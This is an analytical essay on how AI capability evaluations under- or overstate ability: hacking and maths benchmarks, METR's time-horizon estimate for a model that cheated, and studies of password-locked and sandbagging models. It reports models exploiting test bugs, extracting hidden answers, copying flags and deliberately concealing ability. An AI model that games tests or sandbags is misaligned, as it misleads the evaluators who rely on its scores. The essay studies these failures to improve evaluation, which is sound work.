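These results seem to conflict with the view of Benkraouda and colleagues that their models failed more from a lack of competence than a lack of resources. Their evidence is that a larger budget turned only 14% of Opus 4.7's failures and 10% of GPT-5's into successes.

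The results conflict much less when the budget increases are put on the same scale. Going from $3 to $5 is about three-quarters of a doubling, which should add about 4 points at the 5.4 points per doubling in AISI's illustration. Out of about 85 tasks, four runs were rescued for Opus and three for GPT-5, or 4.7 and 3.5 points. This close agreement is partly a coincidence, because AISI's figure was hypothetical and some rescues came simply from having a second try. Still, one would expect only a small gain from such a small increase. Judging by AISI's costs, $3 to $5 probably buys several million tokens, near the low end of AISI's tested range.

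The Reveree runs also show few late successes. Across all nine models, 70% of solves came within two minutes and 85% within five, while failed runs lasted six to eight times as long as successful ones. But half of the 852 failed runs ended because the money ran out, so the results don't show how many of those would have succeeded if they had continued.

The scaffolds also handled long tasks differently. AISI's agent kept one conversation going and summarised it when it grew too long. D-CIPHER, the Reveree scaffold, started each executor afresh and limited the number of planning rounds. Benkraouda and colleagues loosened one limit at a time, so a run with a larger budget could still have hit the limit on planning rounds.

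The same dollar limit allows some models to do more work than others. In failed attempts that used up the budget, GPT-5.4 had taken 129 executor turns and GPT-5 had taken 177, at about the same total cost. This could partly explain why GPT-5.4, the newer model, scored lower.

Benkraouda and colleagues may still be right that many of the failures came from a lack of competence rather than a lack of time. Agents often hadn't recognised a program's core algorithm, and more time doesn't guarantee that they will. But their test supports that conclusion only for slightly larger budgets. Raising the budget to $30 or $60, with context compaction and no limit on rounds, would test it much better.

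### Open problems for $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, tests models on 68 open conjectures posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that he considered important and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run Lean throughout the attempt, so it gets reliable feedback on every step it manages to write formally.

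Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

A pricing error in that test accidentally gave Astra a larger budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had really spent $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra solved a third problem at a cost of $405, but they excluded it from the score. Excluding it doesn't fully correct for the error, because Astra could see its remaining budget and paced itself by the wrong figure. When it had really spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left.

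Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two in the official score, every time. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so repeated attempts under a strict $300 limit would not have solved any of them unless Astra had found a cheaper way to do so. But budget alone wasn't enough, since Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once each in three attempts. The set-ups also varied, so the effects of money, repetition and software cannot be separated.

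The additional problems were expensive to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solved problem at the $300 limit. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The official run nominally accounts for about $20,000 of that, but at Astra's real prices it must have cost closer to $37,000. That run had already solved problem 1, so the remaining $180,000 or so added only problems 548 and 571, at about $90,000 each.

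Astra made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. This doesn't show that Astra can't solve those problems, because it attempted each one only two to five times. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

Requiring a Lean proof also uses up budget. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

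By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its scores because they didn't follow the benchmark's protocol. The difference between two problems and 17 also includes other solvers' work, so it isn't Astra's elicitation gap.

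## When does a high score overstate what a model can do?

A score is a lower bound on ability only if the model really solved the tasks it got points for. It can overstate ability if the model had memorized a solution, if the test gave points for something other than the intended skill, or if the evaluator provided help that a real user would lack.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* describes a challenge that DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently solved from memory. The model was supposed to download a program called warm and run it to get the flag, but the download failed and the model found only empty files on its own machine. It then wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and produced the correct flag, which ordinary scoring counts as a success.

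CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a fault in the scoring of a different hacking test. GPT-4o had to exploit a known vulnerability by sending a server a request that would cause an infinite loop. Instead, GPT-4o sent random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so GPT-4o got the point without using the vulnerability.

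Even a sound CTF task gives a model some help. He et al. point out that the task identifies the target, that the target is known to be vulnerable, and that nobody is defending it. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of runs on such tasks, or once every 1.7 runs. If it runs once on each of 100 programs, and only two have a flaw it can reach, the same success rate means it will find 1.2 of them on average, or one every 83 runs. The 60% is accurate for the test but is a poor guide to how many runs a real search would take.

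### How often does a model get the flag without an attack?

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag* ran six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. It used language models to label each step of each run, then checked whether the tested model had attacked the target before the flag first appeared. Humans reviewed cases where the flag appeared only in the tested model's reasoning.

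| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By an attack it carried out | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Neither | 171 | 16.2% |

In 151 of the last group, the challenge had exposed the flag, for example in a file that the model could read. Only 17 flags came from memory or from an outside source. Fixing faulty challenges would therefore remove more of these unsupported solves than preventing recall of flags would. But 17 probably understates memory's influence, because the analysis counts a solve as ordinary if the model carries out an attack it remembers. Palisade's check for remembered flags also missed such cases.

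The paper reports that counting only executed attacks lowers the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%. These must be percentage points, because 27.1% of flags came without an executed attack, so the relative drop would average 27.1%. The rule is too strict, since it rejects the 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning. Counting those as solves reduces the average drop to about 12 points. Some of the remaining verdicts are probably wrong too, because security researchers who judged a sample again agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that a model had got a flag from the target without a demonstrated attack.

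Cheating looks much rarer in figures from Hamin and Edelman, who searched CAISI's records in 2025. They found that models had solved Cybench tasks by looking up flags or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of runs, whereas the 2026 analysis found no support for 31.0% of the Cybench flags. The two figures are compatible because the 0.3% is a lower bound that covers only online lookups and is a share of all runs, including failures, while the 31.0% includes exposed flags and is a share of successes only. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, the test that GPT-4o passed with random data, models crashed the server in at least 4.8% of runs.

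### Did the instruction stop recall or make the prompt worse?

*CTFusion*, a paper from May 2026, tests agents on live competitions, whose solutions nobody has published yet. It entered two agents, each with three models, in five competitions in July and August 2025, after the models' training data ended. All the agents played as one team. Software between them and the competition server tracked each agent's progress separately and forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the experiment had little effect on the human competitors.

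The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of the older ones from NYU CTF Bench. The live challenges may have been harder. CTFtime, a website that ranks hacking teams, gives each competition a weight that roughly indicates its difficulty. The weights averaged 39.6 for the live competitions and 31.6 for the older ones. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

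They also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on the older challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. Those percentages are consistent with 68 and 130 solves out of 540. The logs contained 63 cases of the agent copying a flag and eight of it using a published solution. In one case it installed a Python package that contained every flag in the benchmark. These 71 cases could explain all 62 extra solves, although some may have been repeated attempts at the same challenge. Offering search is reasonable elicitation because a real attacker can also search the web, but an attacker is unlikely to find a published solution for their particular target.

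To measure the effect of memory, the team added an instruction to D-CIPHER's ordinary prompt telling the model to rely on its own reasoning and "not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 23 to 18, each out of 180.

Chance may explain some of the drop. The paper doesn't report how many challenges went from solved to unsolved and how many went the other way. If 24 were lost and 10 gained, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. If 34 were lost and 20 gained, the figure would be closer to 8%.

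The researchers think the drop probably reflects remembered solutions. But the instruction forbids all pre-trained knowledge, which includes everything a model knows about RSA or debuggers. The researchers meant to allow ordinary security knowledge, but a model that took the wording literally might avoid a standard attack. Unhelpful instructions can lower scores without affecting recall, as the ledger prompt apparently did for GPT-5 in the Reveree experiment. The instruction might also fail to stop recall, because a model may not be able to tell a remembered solution from one it has worked out. In that case the drop would understate the effect of memory.

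Running both prompts on fresh challenges would help show whether the instruction lowers scores by reducing recall or by making the prompt worse. Models can't remember solutions to fresh challenges, so any drop there would come from the wording. If the instruction lowered success by 29% on old challenges and by 5% on equally difficult fresh ones, most of the original drop would probably be due to reduced recall. If it lowered both by 29%, the worse prompt would explain the whole drop.

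The live competitions were too hard for this test. With the same two models, D-CIPHER succeeded in only 19 of 352 live attempts, counting each model on each challenge as one attempt. A 29% drop would remove five or six solves, which could easily happen by chance. The test needs stronger models or many more fresh challenges of moderate difficulty. A narrower instruction, such as one forbidding only remembered solutions to the particular challenge, would also be less likely to discourage models from using ordinary knowledge.

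### Changing the code but keeping the exploit

Evaluators can also make old challenges look unfamiliar. *Capture the Flags* (February 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the program does. The same exploit still works, so a model that understands it should be able to solve the new version.

*Capture the Flags* uses 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, all of which earlier models could solve reliably. It includes 23 altered versions of each. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, attempted every version five times, and four of them did so again with high reasoning effort. Each run had a limit of 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions.

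| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Conditional statements with no effect | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition, in smaller amounts | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation, alone or with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

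The obfuscation software encrypts text in the program and compresses the code. Even the success rates of 22.9% to 28.8% overstate what the models can do, because three of the 16 challenges only require running the program, and models almost always solved those. On the other 13, the success rate was roughly 5% to 12%.

The renaming result suggests that models didn't depend on familiar names. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 also coped with larger changes to a Cybench challenge called Primary Knowledge. The puzzle resembles RSA, but its number n is a single prime instead of a product of two primes, which makes decryption easy. After the tool had renamed everything and added all four kinds of clutter, the model couldn't view the whole file at once. It searched for words such as "encrypt" and "flag", read the lines around the matches, found the encryption step and solved the puzzle.

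The large drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because the altered versions also take more work. Models made almost twice as many tool calls when the code contained all four additions, and 97.9% of all failed runs hit the token limit. One DeepSeek run on an obfuscated version made a mistake in its decompression script and ran out of tokens soon after fixing it. Larger token budgets helped considerably in AISI's experiments, so many of these failed runs might have succeeded with one.

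The obfuscation results suggest that these models had not memorised many of the flags. Obfuscation rewrites the program without changing its behaviour, so the flag presumably stays the same, and a model that remembered it could have submitted it without reading the code. The models rarely did this on the 13 harder challenges. The task description didn't change, so they may still have remembered the general method.

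### One model, three time horizons

The way evaluators count cheating can change a result far more than most prompts do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct agent. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

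| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates differ only in how METR counted the cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a ten-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 3/10 if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 if those runs are left out, and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. Ten hours would therefore be above, at or below the model's 50% horizon, respectively.

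None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes the model would have done about as well in them as in its honest runs, and it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success treats getting around a test as equivalent to completing hours of software work. Undetected cheating would inflate the estimate under every rule.

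The two larger estimates also extrapolate well beyond the longest tasks, which take humans about a day according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a different rule could also change its rank.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. It also thinks the evaluation prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the prompt could therefore raise or lower the measured horizon without changing how well the model writes software.

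### Choosing an answer with the answer key

Repeated attempts can overstate ability when the evaluator uses the answer key to find the best one. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in 10% of its runs. Then

pass@10 = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

A user who runs the model ten times gets ten answers but has no key. Picking one at random gives the right answer 10% of the time, no better than running the model once. In general, the user's success rate is

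pass@k × q,

where q is the chance of choosing a correct answer when there is at least one. An evaluator who reports pass@k as the user's success rate assumes that q is 1. In this example, choosing at random gives a q of only 15%. A majority vote can do better if the wrong answers are scattered. For the further-trained version of Codex, choosing the most confident answer gave a q of 57% (44.5% / 77.5%).

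Pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts matches the answer key, so a model can score well by guessing. If a model can narrow an answer down to 20 whole numbers but can't tell which is right, ten independent random guesses would include the correct one 40% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten guesses would include it 94% of the time.

This objection doesn't apply to captured flags because the user can check them, so q is close to 1. Models are also unlikely to guess a flag correctly. CAISI found that they often tried to on Cybench but never succeeded. Formal proofs can be checked too. A mathematician can generate a thousand attempts and keep one that Lean accepts, as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

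A reliable checker solves only the selection problem. It would still accept a flag the model had copied from a website. Real attackers may also get fewer attempts than a benchmark allows, because failed attacks on a company's server could alert its security staff.

### Does the cost of missing a danger justify generous protocols?

People who assess dangerous abilities have a reason to accept some overstatement. If they wrongly conclude that a model can carry out a serious attack, its developer may add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release, but if they miss a real ability, people may be harmed.

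Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of unnecessary precautions. Precautions are worthwhile when the expected cost of going without them is higher, that is, when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing an ability the model has is nine times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability that the model has the ability is above 10%. This is a good reason to act on uncertain evidence and to give the model tools, a large budget and many attempts, since a capable attacker could do the same.

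The risk of missing a dangerous ability is only a weak reason to count faulty solves. In an invented example, an evaluator initially gives a model a 5% chance of having such an ability. With loose scoring, 90% of models that have the ability pass, but so do 60% of those that lack it, because they can copy answers or exploit the scoring. Strict scoring rejects these solves, so only 5% of models without the ability pass, but it also wrongly fails a few capable models.

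| Scoring | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability of the ability after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Strict | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |

With loose scoring, even a pass leaves the probability that the model has the ability below the 10% threshold, so no result should lead to precautions. With strict scoring, a pass clearly justifies them, and a fail is about as reassuring as it was before. If the evaluator took the inflated passes at face value, 60% of the models without the ability would get unnecessary precautions.

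Scoring can also be too strict. If it rejected most genuine solves, a fail would no longer be good evidence that the model can't do the task. Giving the model hints, such as the list of vulnerable web addresses, can be fair if real attackers would probably have the same information.

Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability, though often not the one the test was meant to measure. According to CyberScoop, AISI tested for cheating in CTF tasks, including attacking unrelated systems and probing the evaluation software for solutions. A model that breaks into the evaluation software hasn't solved the assigned puzzle, but it has shown some hacking skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code is also relevant to a hacking assessment, though it doesn't show that the model can complete a long software project.

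Although the 270-hour estimate was the most cautious choice, METR did not adopt it for that reason alone. It also considered OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, so it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

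## How can evaluators tell whether they have elicited enough?

Strict scoring removes points that a model didn't earn, but the remaining score can still be too low because there may be a better protocol that nobody has tried. An evaluator can show that a model is able to do a task by getting it to do the task, but has no comparable way to show that it can't. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that an ability a model has but doesn't display can look exactly like one it lacks.

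How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance that some protocol in Π would raise the score by at least ten points. Let r be the probability that the search would find such a protocol if one existed. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

0.5(1 − r) / [0.5(1 − r) + 0.5] = (1 − r) / (2 − r).

With r = 0.2 this is 44%, so the search has taught the evaluator very little. With r = 0.9 it is 9%.

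Effort is a poor guide to r. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 random rewordings of a prompt and none helps. If 10% of such rewordings were better, all 30 would fail only 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so better wordings are probably rare. But an attacker needs only one better wording, and the evaluator has learned nothing about whether a debugger would help.

### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

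One way to estimate r is to create a gap of known size and see which methods close it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The trained models did well with the password and badly without it.

The team then tried to restore the good performance without using the password. The result of such a test can be expressed as the share of the gap recovered:

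(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the gap.

Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving competition problems from MATH, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

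The quality of the demonstrations limited what fine-tuning could recover. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote the demonstrations, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their scores with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

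They also tried reinforcement learning for tasks that nobody can demonstrate but a program can mark. In each round of one method, the model attempted 640 problems, and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. If the model gets 10% of the problems right, all 64 can be correct. If it gets 0.5% right, only about three of the 64 will be. The method recovered most of the performance on the two code tasks but did much worse on MATH, where the locked models imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics. The same difficulty could arise with FrontierMath problems that a model almost never solves.

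Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared a wider range of methods. They tested password-locked models and a new kind made with circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs. The circuit-broken models were harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability.

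Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators can do it, and their results suggest that combining methods helps. An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have wrongly expected it to work on code. Hacking runs and long mathematical solutions resemble the code task more than the multiple-choice one, so recovering multiple-choice answers with a prompt search is weak evidence that the search will work for hacking or mathematics.

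In those experiments, the researchers knew that every locked model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who lacked that knowledge, which is a more realistic situation. One team trained five models, some of which concealed their ability on certain tests, while others had only harmless quirks. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals to work out which were which, and classified one of the five correctly.

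Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test brought every concealing model back to full performance. It also raised the scores of some ordinary models, so even with training, the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly. This matters less for elicitation than for catching concealment, since the evaluator would use the higher score whether or not the model was concealing its ability.

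Demonstrations from other tests, on which the models weren't underperforming, had no such effect. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations in one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and that code demonstrations helped with mathematics, but their demonstrations came from areas in which the model was locked. Both results make sense if training has to correct the underperformance somewhere before the correction can spread.

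Full fine-tuning may not be the best elicitation method, even for deliberately planted capability gaps. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and outperformed it in nearly all comparisons. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method did better with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. An evaluator who treated full fine-tuning results as the upper limit would have underestimated what these models could do.

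### Does planted hiding resemble ordinary under-elicitation?

A capability gap created on purpose may be easier to close than a natural one. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, and its training included good answers as well as bad ones. Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to need more examples when good answers are less prominent in the model. They consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

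Some of the locks were also fairly easy to weaken. On two of the four tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards by fine-tuning. The models locked from the start did eventually unlock, which is some evidence that the main result doesn't depend on the lock being superficial.

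The way researchers plant a behaviour can also change which methods work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability methods, which look for a behaviour in a model's internals, work depends strongly on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The methods tested included steering, so its failure in the experiments by Hofstätter and colleagues may partly reflect how they hid the ability.

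For hacking, the larger difference is why the model underperforms. A locked model has everything it needs to give a good answer, but the early agents on InterCode-CTF often didn't, so a method that removes locks well won't necessarily reveal that a scaffold cuts off long outputs. Greenblatt and colleagues say their tests cover abilities that some prompt could bring out and may not indicate what tools would add.

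Evaluators could instead plant ordinary faults in a working hacking agent, such as by shortening its memory or removing a package, and give it to a second team that doesn't know what has changed. The share of the lost score that the team recovers would be a more relevant estimate of r for hacking tests.

### What fine-tuning can show about a prompt search

If fine-tuning on a few good solutions raises a score well above the best prompt's, the prompt search missed some of the model's capability. If it doesn't, the evaluator has some reason to think the prompts were adequate. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains what else must be true before an evaluator can treat the elicited score as an upper limit.

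The essay distinguishes two ways a model could exceed its test score. The first is that people might use it more skilfully than the evaluators did, which depends on how the two groups compare in skill and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than the lone attackers it is meant to represent, but it can't match all the researchers who might improve an openly released model over several years. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which is useful only while the developer still controls the model.

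The model itself might also do better in real use than in the test. An evaluator who relies on prompting a model trained to comply with every request needs three premises to rule this out:

- The evaluator has listed the plausible reasons for underperformance, such as reluctance to do harmful tasks, imitation of human limits, or deliberate concealment.
- General training in following requests has removed most of them. This is likely for a habit that shows up across many tasks, but less likely for one confined to a few important ones.
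- The remaining reasons are improbable for this model.

Redwood Research defends the third premise partly by arguing that the models available when it wrote weren't capable of targeted concealment. That argument has weakened because, according to Taylor and colleagues, frontier models already had many of the abilities needed for such concealment by December 2025.

Fine-tuning on the particular task replaces the second and third premises with a different set.

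| Premise | When it fails |
|---|---|
| A model that underperforms on the test also underperforms on the training tasks | There are few training tasks, or they differ from the test |
| Training penalises underperformance | The model is better than its demonstrators or graders, or works best in a way they wouldn't think of |
| Training removes what it penalises | There are too few examples, the problem is too rare to affect training much, or the ability isn't one that training can bring out |

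Small samples can make the first premise false even when the evaluator divides the tasks at random. If a model underperforms on only one of ten tasks and the evaluator uses five for training, there is a 50% chance that the affected task is left for the test and training never corrects the problem.

The second premise can fail for ordinary reasons. In an example from Redwood Research, AI agents working on research-engineering tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts might make them worse. Human-written examples in a prompt had a similar effect on Mathstral. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that demonstrations provide no signal for discovering a behaviour they don't contain.

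Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the best approach, but the model has to try it occasionally. Human overseers can help by suggesting approaches. That works less well when there are many possible approaches and people can't guess which suits the model.

On the third premise, Redwood Research considers tests with planted underperformance the strongest evidence, especially if researchers plant it in several different ways. But these tests can only check whether a method recovers performance that someone has already seen, so they can't check whether it recovers an ability that nobody has ever brought out.

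If a score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a dictionary. Whether the model already had the ability matters if users can only write prompts, but much less if they can fine-tune the model themselves.

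*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. It trains only a random fraction p of the model's parameters and computes

R = (score when training a fraction p) / (score when training all parameters).

It then does the same with similar models that are assumed to lack the behaviour. Suppose that training 1% of the parameters gives R = 0.8 for the first model and 0.3 for the others. The first model needed much less change, which suggests that the behaviour was already there. This comparison depends on the other models really lacking the behaviour.

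### Fine-tuning on hacking tasks

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used fine-tuning to look for missed hacking ability in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, with a command line and a web browser, and tested it on professional-level challenges held out of training. The score rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval.

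The team also fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful runs, and had it choose the best of several commands at each step. The paper reports that neither these methods nor extra attempts added more than four percentage points. Many more attempts could add much more, since a fitted curve implies that 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of the professional set.

This is fairly good evidence that training on a few hundred more challenges wouldn't have helped gpt-oss much. It had already been trained extensively to use tools, and it never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also added little. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

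It is weaker evidence that the whole search went far enough. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, made formatting errors, and gave up on promising approaches. A better scaffold can fix some such faults, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and their training set small.

Fine-tuning helped more in a smaller study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 33 successful runs by an agent using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, and fine-tuned the model on them for five passes. The model then did better on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks it hadn't trained on, at every number of attempts the team measured.

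Ten passes of fine-tuning made the model's attempts more alike. On the tasks used for training, single attempts succeeded more often, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts fell. An evaluator who uses fine-tuning to check a prompt search should therefore compare the two methods at the same number of attempts, and preferably at more than one number.

### Letting other teams search

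Evaluators tend to look for the kinds of improvements they already know, and outside teams may know others. If each of five teams had an independent 30% chance of finding a better protocol, the chance that at least one would find one would be 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Real teams read the same papers and use the same software, so the true figure would be lower.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions that Palisade opened to AI teams in March 2025. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges, a 48-hour limit and $7,500 in prizes. Agents could solve every challenge on their own machines. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges, which were more varied.

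| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade, ReAct&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | 3 |

CAI placed 20th in the first event, where 403 teams registered and 158 solved at least one challenge. It placed 859th of 8,129 teams in the second, where about half of the teams solved nothing. Petrov and Volkov estimate that AI agents could solve half of the challenges that took a median human participant about an hour.

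The first event gives only limited support to Palisade's argument for crowdsourcing. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that ReAct&Plan, its agent that scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half of the challenges. ReAct&Plan solved 14 and four other agents solved 19, so Palisade's specialised agent was not the best available. But one of those four was Palisade's own entry, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt for CTF tasks, and no outside team solved more challenges than it did.

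Large differences in effort also had no visible effect there. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's had spent 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges. Each agent had only one challenge left, so the event couldn't show whether the extra work had produced a better agent. But it did show that the elicitation gap on those challenges was at most one solve.

The second event is a better example of something the organisers missed. CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's best agent solved five, so Palisade would have reported 8% instead of 32% if it had run the evaluation alone. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software wasn't designed to interact with outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required. That can't explain every missed challenge, because about 20 needed no outside machine and that agent solved only five. Petrov and Volkov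 don't name the model behind each agent, so part of CAI's lead may also come from a better model.

Open competitions attract only some of the people who might find a better protocol. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in automated hacking, and none of them took part. CAI, the only start-up in the contest, had approached Palisade uninvited. Only CAI and Palisade entered the second event. A competition in which nobody beats the evaluator's score is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator has elicited enough when few teams enter, or when those with the best methods have reasons to keep them private.

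### When extra effort stops raising the score

Evaluators often stop when more attempts, turns or tokens no longer help. A flat curve of this kind is useful evidence about the quantity on its horizontal axis, but even there it can be misleading. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues cite a common model of repeated attempts in which the gains shrink steadily. With positive constants a and b, it can be written as

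pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)).

Their agent solved 58% of the InterCode-CTF test tasks on a single attempt, which gives a = 0.545. If b were 0.5, a hypothetical value, nine attempts would solve 83.4% and ten would solve 84.2%. The tenth attempt adds less than one percentage point, so the curve looks almost flat there, even though a hundred attempts would solve 94.7%. Success curves like AISI's partly avoid this problem by measuring the gain from each doubling of the budget instead of each extra unit.

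In the actual experiment, the gains also shrank as the team raised the number of attempts from 1 to 10 and the number of turns from 10 to 30. The team then had the same model read the record of each failed attempt and revise the task prompt for the next one. With the same number of attempts, this solved more tasks than repeating the original prompt, and each revision required only one extra call to the model.

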